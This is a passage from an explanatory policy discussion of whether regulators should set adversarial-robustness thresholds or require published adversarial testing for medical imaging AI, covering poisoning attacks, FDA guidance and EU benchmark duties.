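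Regulators would find it hard to set a single robustness threshold, because it would mean little without a maximum perturbation, a type of attack and an assumption about the attacker's knowledge. The chest X-ray model whose detector Levy and colleagues defeated would have met an 80% accuracy threshold under the original attack but not under the adapted one. A fixed test would also tempt manufacturers to train their models against that test alone. A score for resistance to perturbations would not cover forged scans.

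### Should adversarial tests be mandatory?

Abtahi and colleagues, who reviewed poisoning attacks on medical models, want regulators to require adversarial testing. The main argument for requiring it is that accuracy on clean images does not measure vulnerability to attack, and manufacturers have little reason to publish bad results voluntarily. Hospitals usually have neither the model's weights nor the expertise to run white-box attacks themselves.

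Others would spend the money on access control and ordinary security first. Levy, Amit and Mirsky, for example, recommend securing hospital systems and signing images. In a May 2025 guide published by IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, US agencies also write that the security of training data "depends on robust, fundamental cybersecurity protection". Device makers object on other grounds, and McCarty (2025) reports in *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions* that two major trade associations consider the FDA's draft at least partly redundant with its existing guidance.

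Part of this dispute comes from treating testing and robust training as one expense. Raff and colleagues object to robust training on economic grounds, but a test costs far less and leaves the model unchanged. The maker would pay for the test, while the hospital pays for its own network, so a testing rule need not take money from hospital security unless makers raise their prices.

The case for ordinary security is stronger against outsiders, who must gain access to an image before they can exploit a weakness in the model, than against a clinic or trial company that produces the images itself. A mandatory test is therefore easier to justify for tools whose output an insurer or regulator accepts without a second reading than for a triage tool whose X-rays a radiologist reads anyway.

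A useful first rule would require makers to publish how their products perform against a common set of attacks, including one adapted to each product's own defences, but would not set a pass mark. Europe's disclosure duty covers part of this, but a hospital cannot compare two products if every maker chooses its own attack. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage shared benchmarks and measurement methods, which could make results comparable before the duties begin in 2028.
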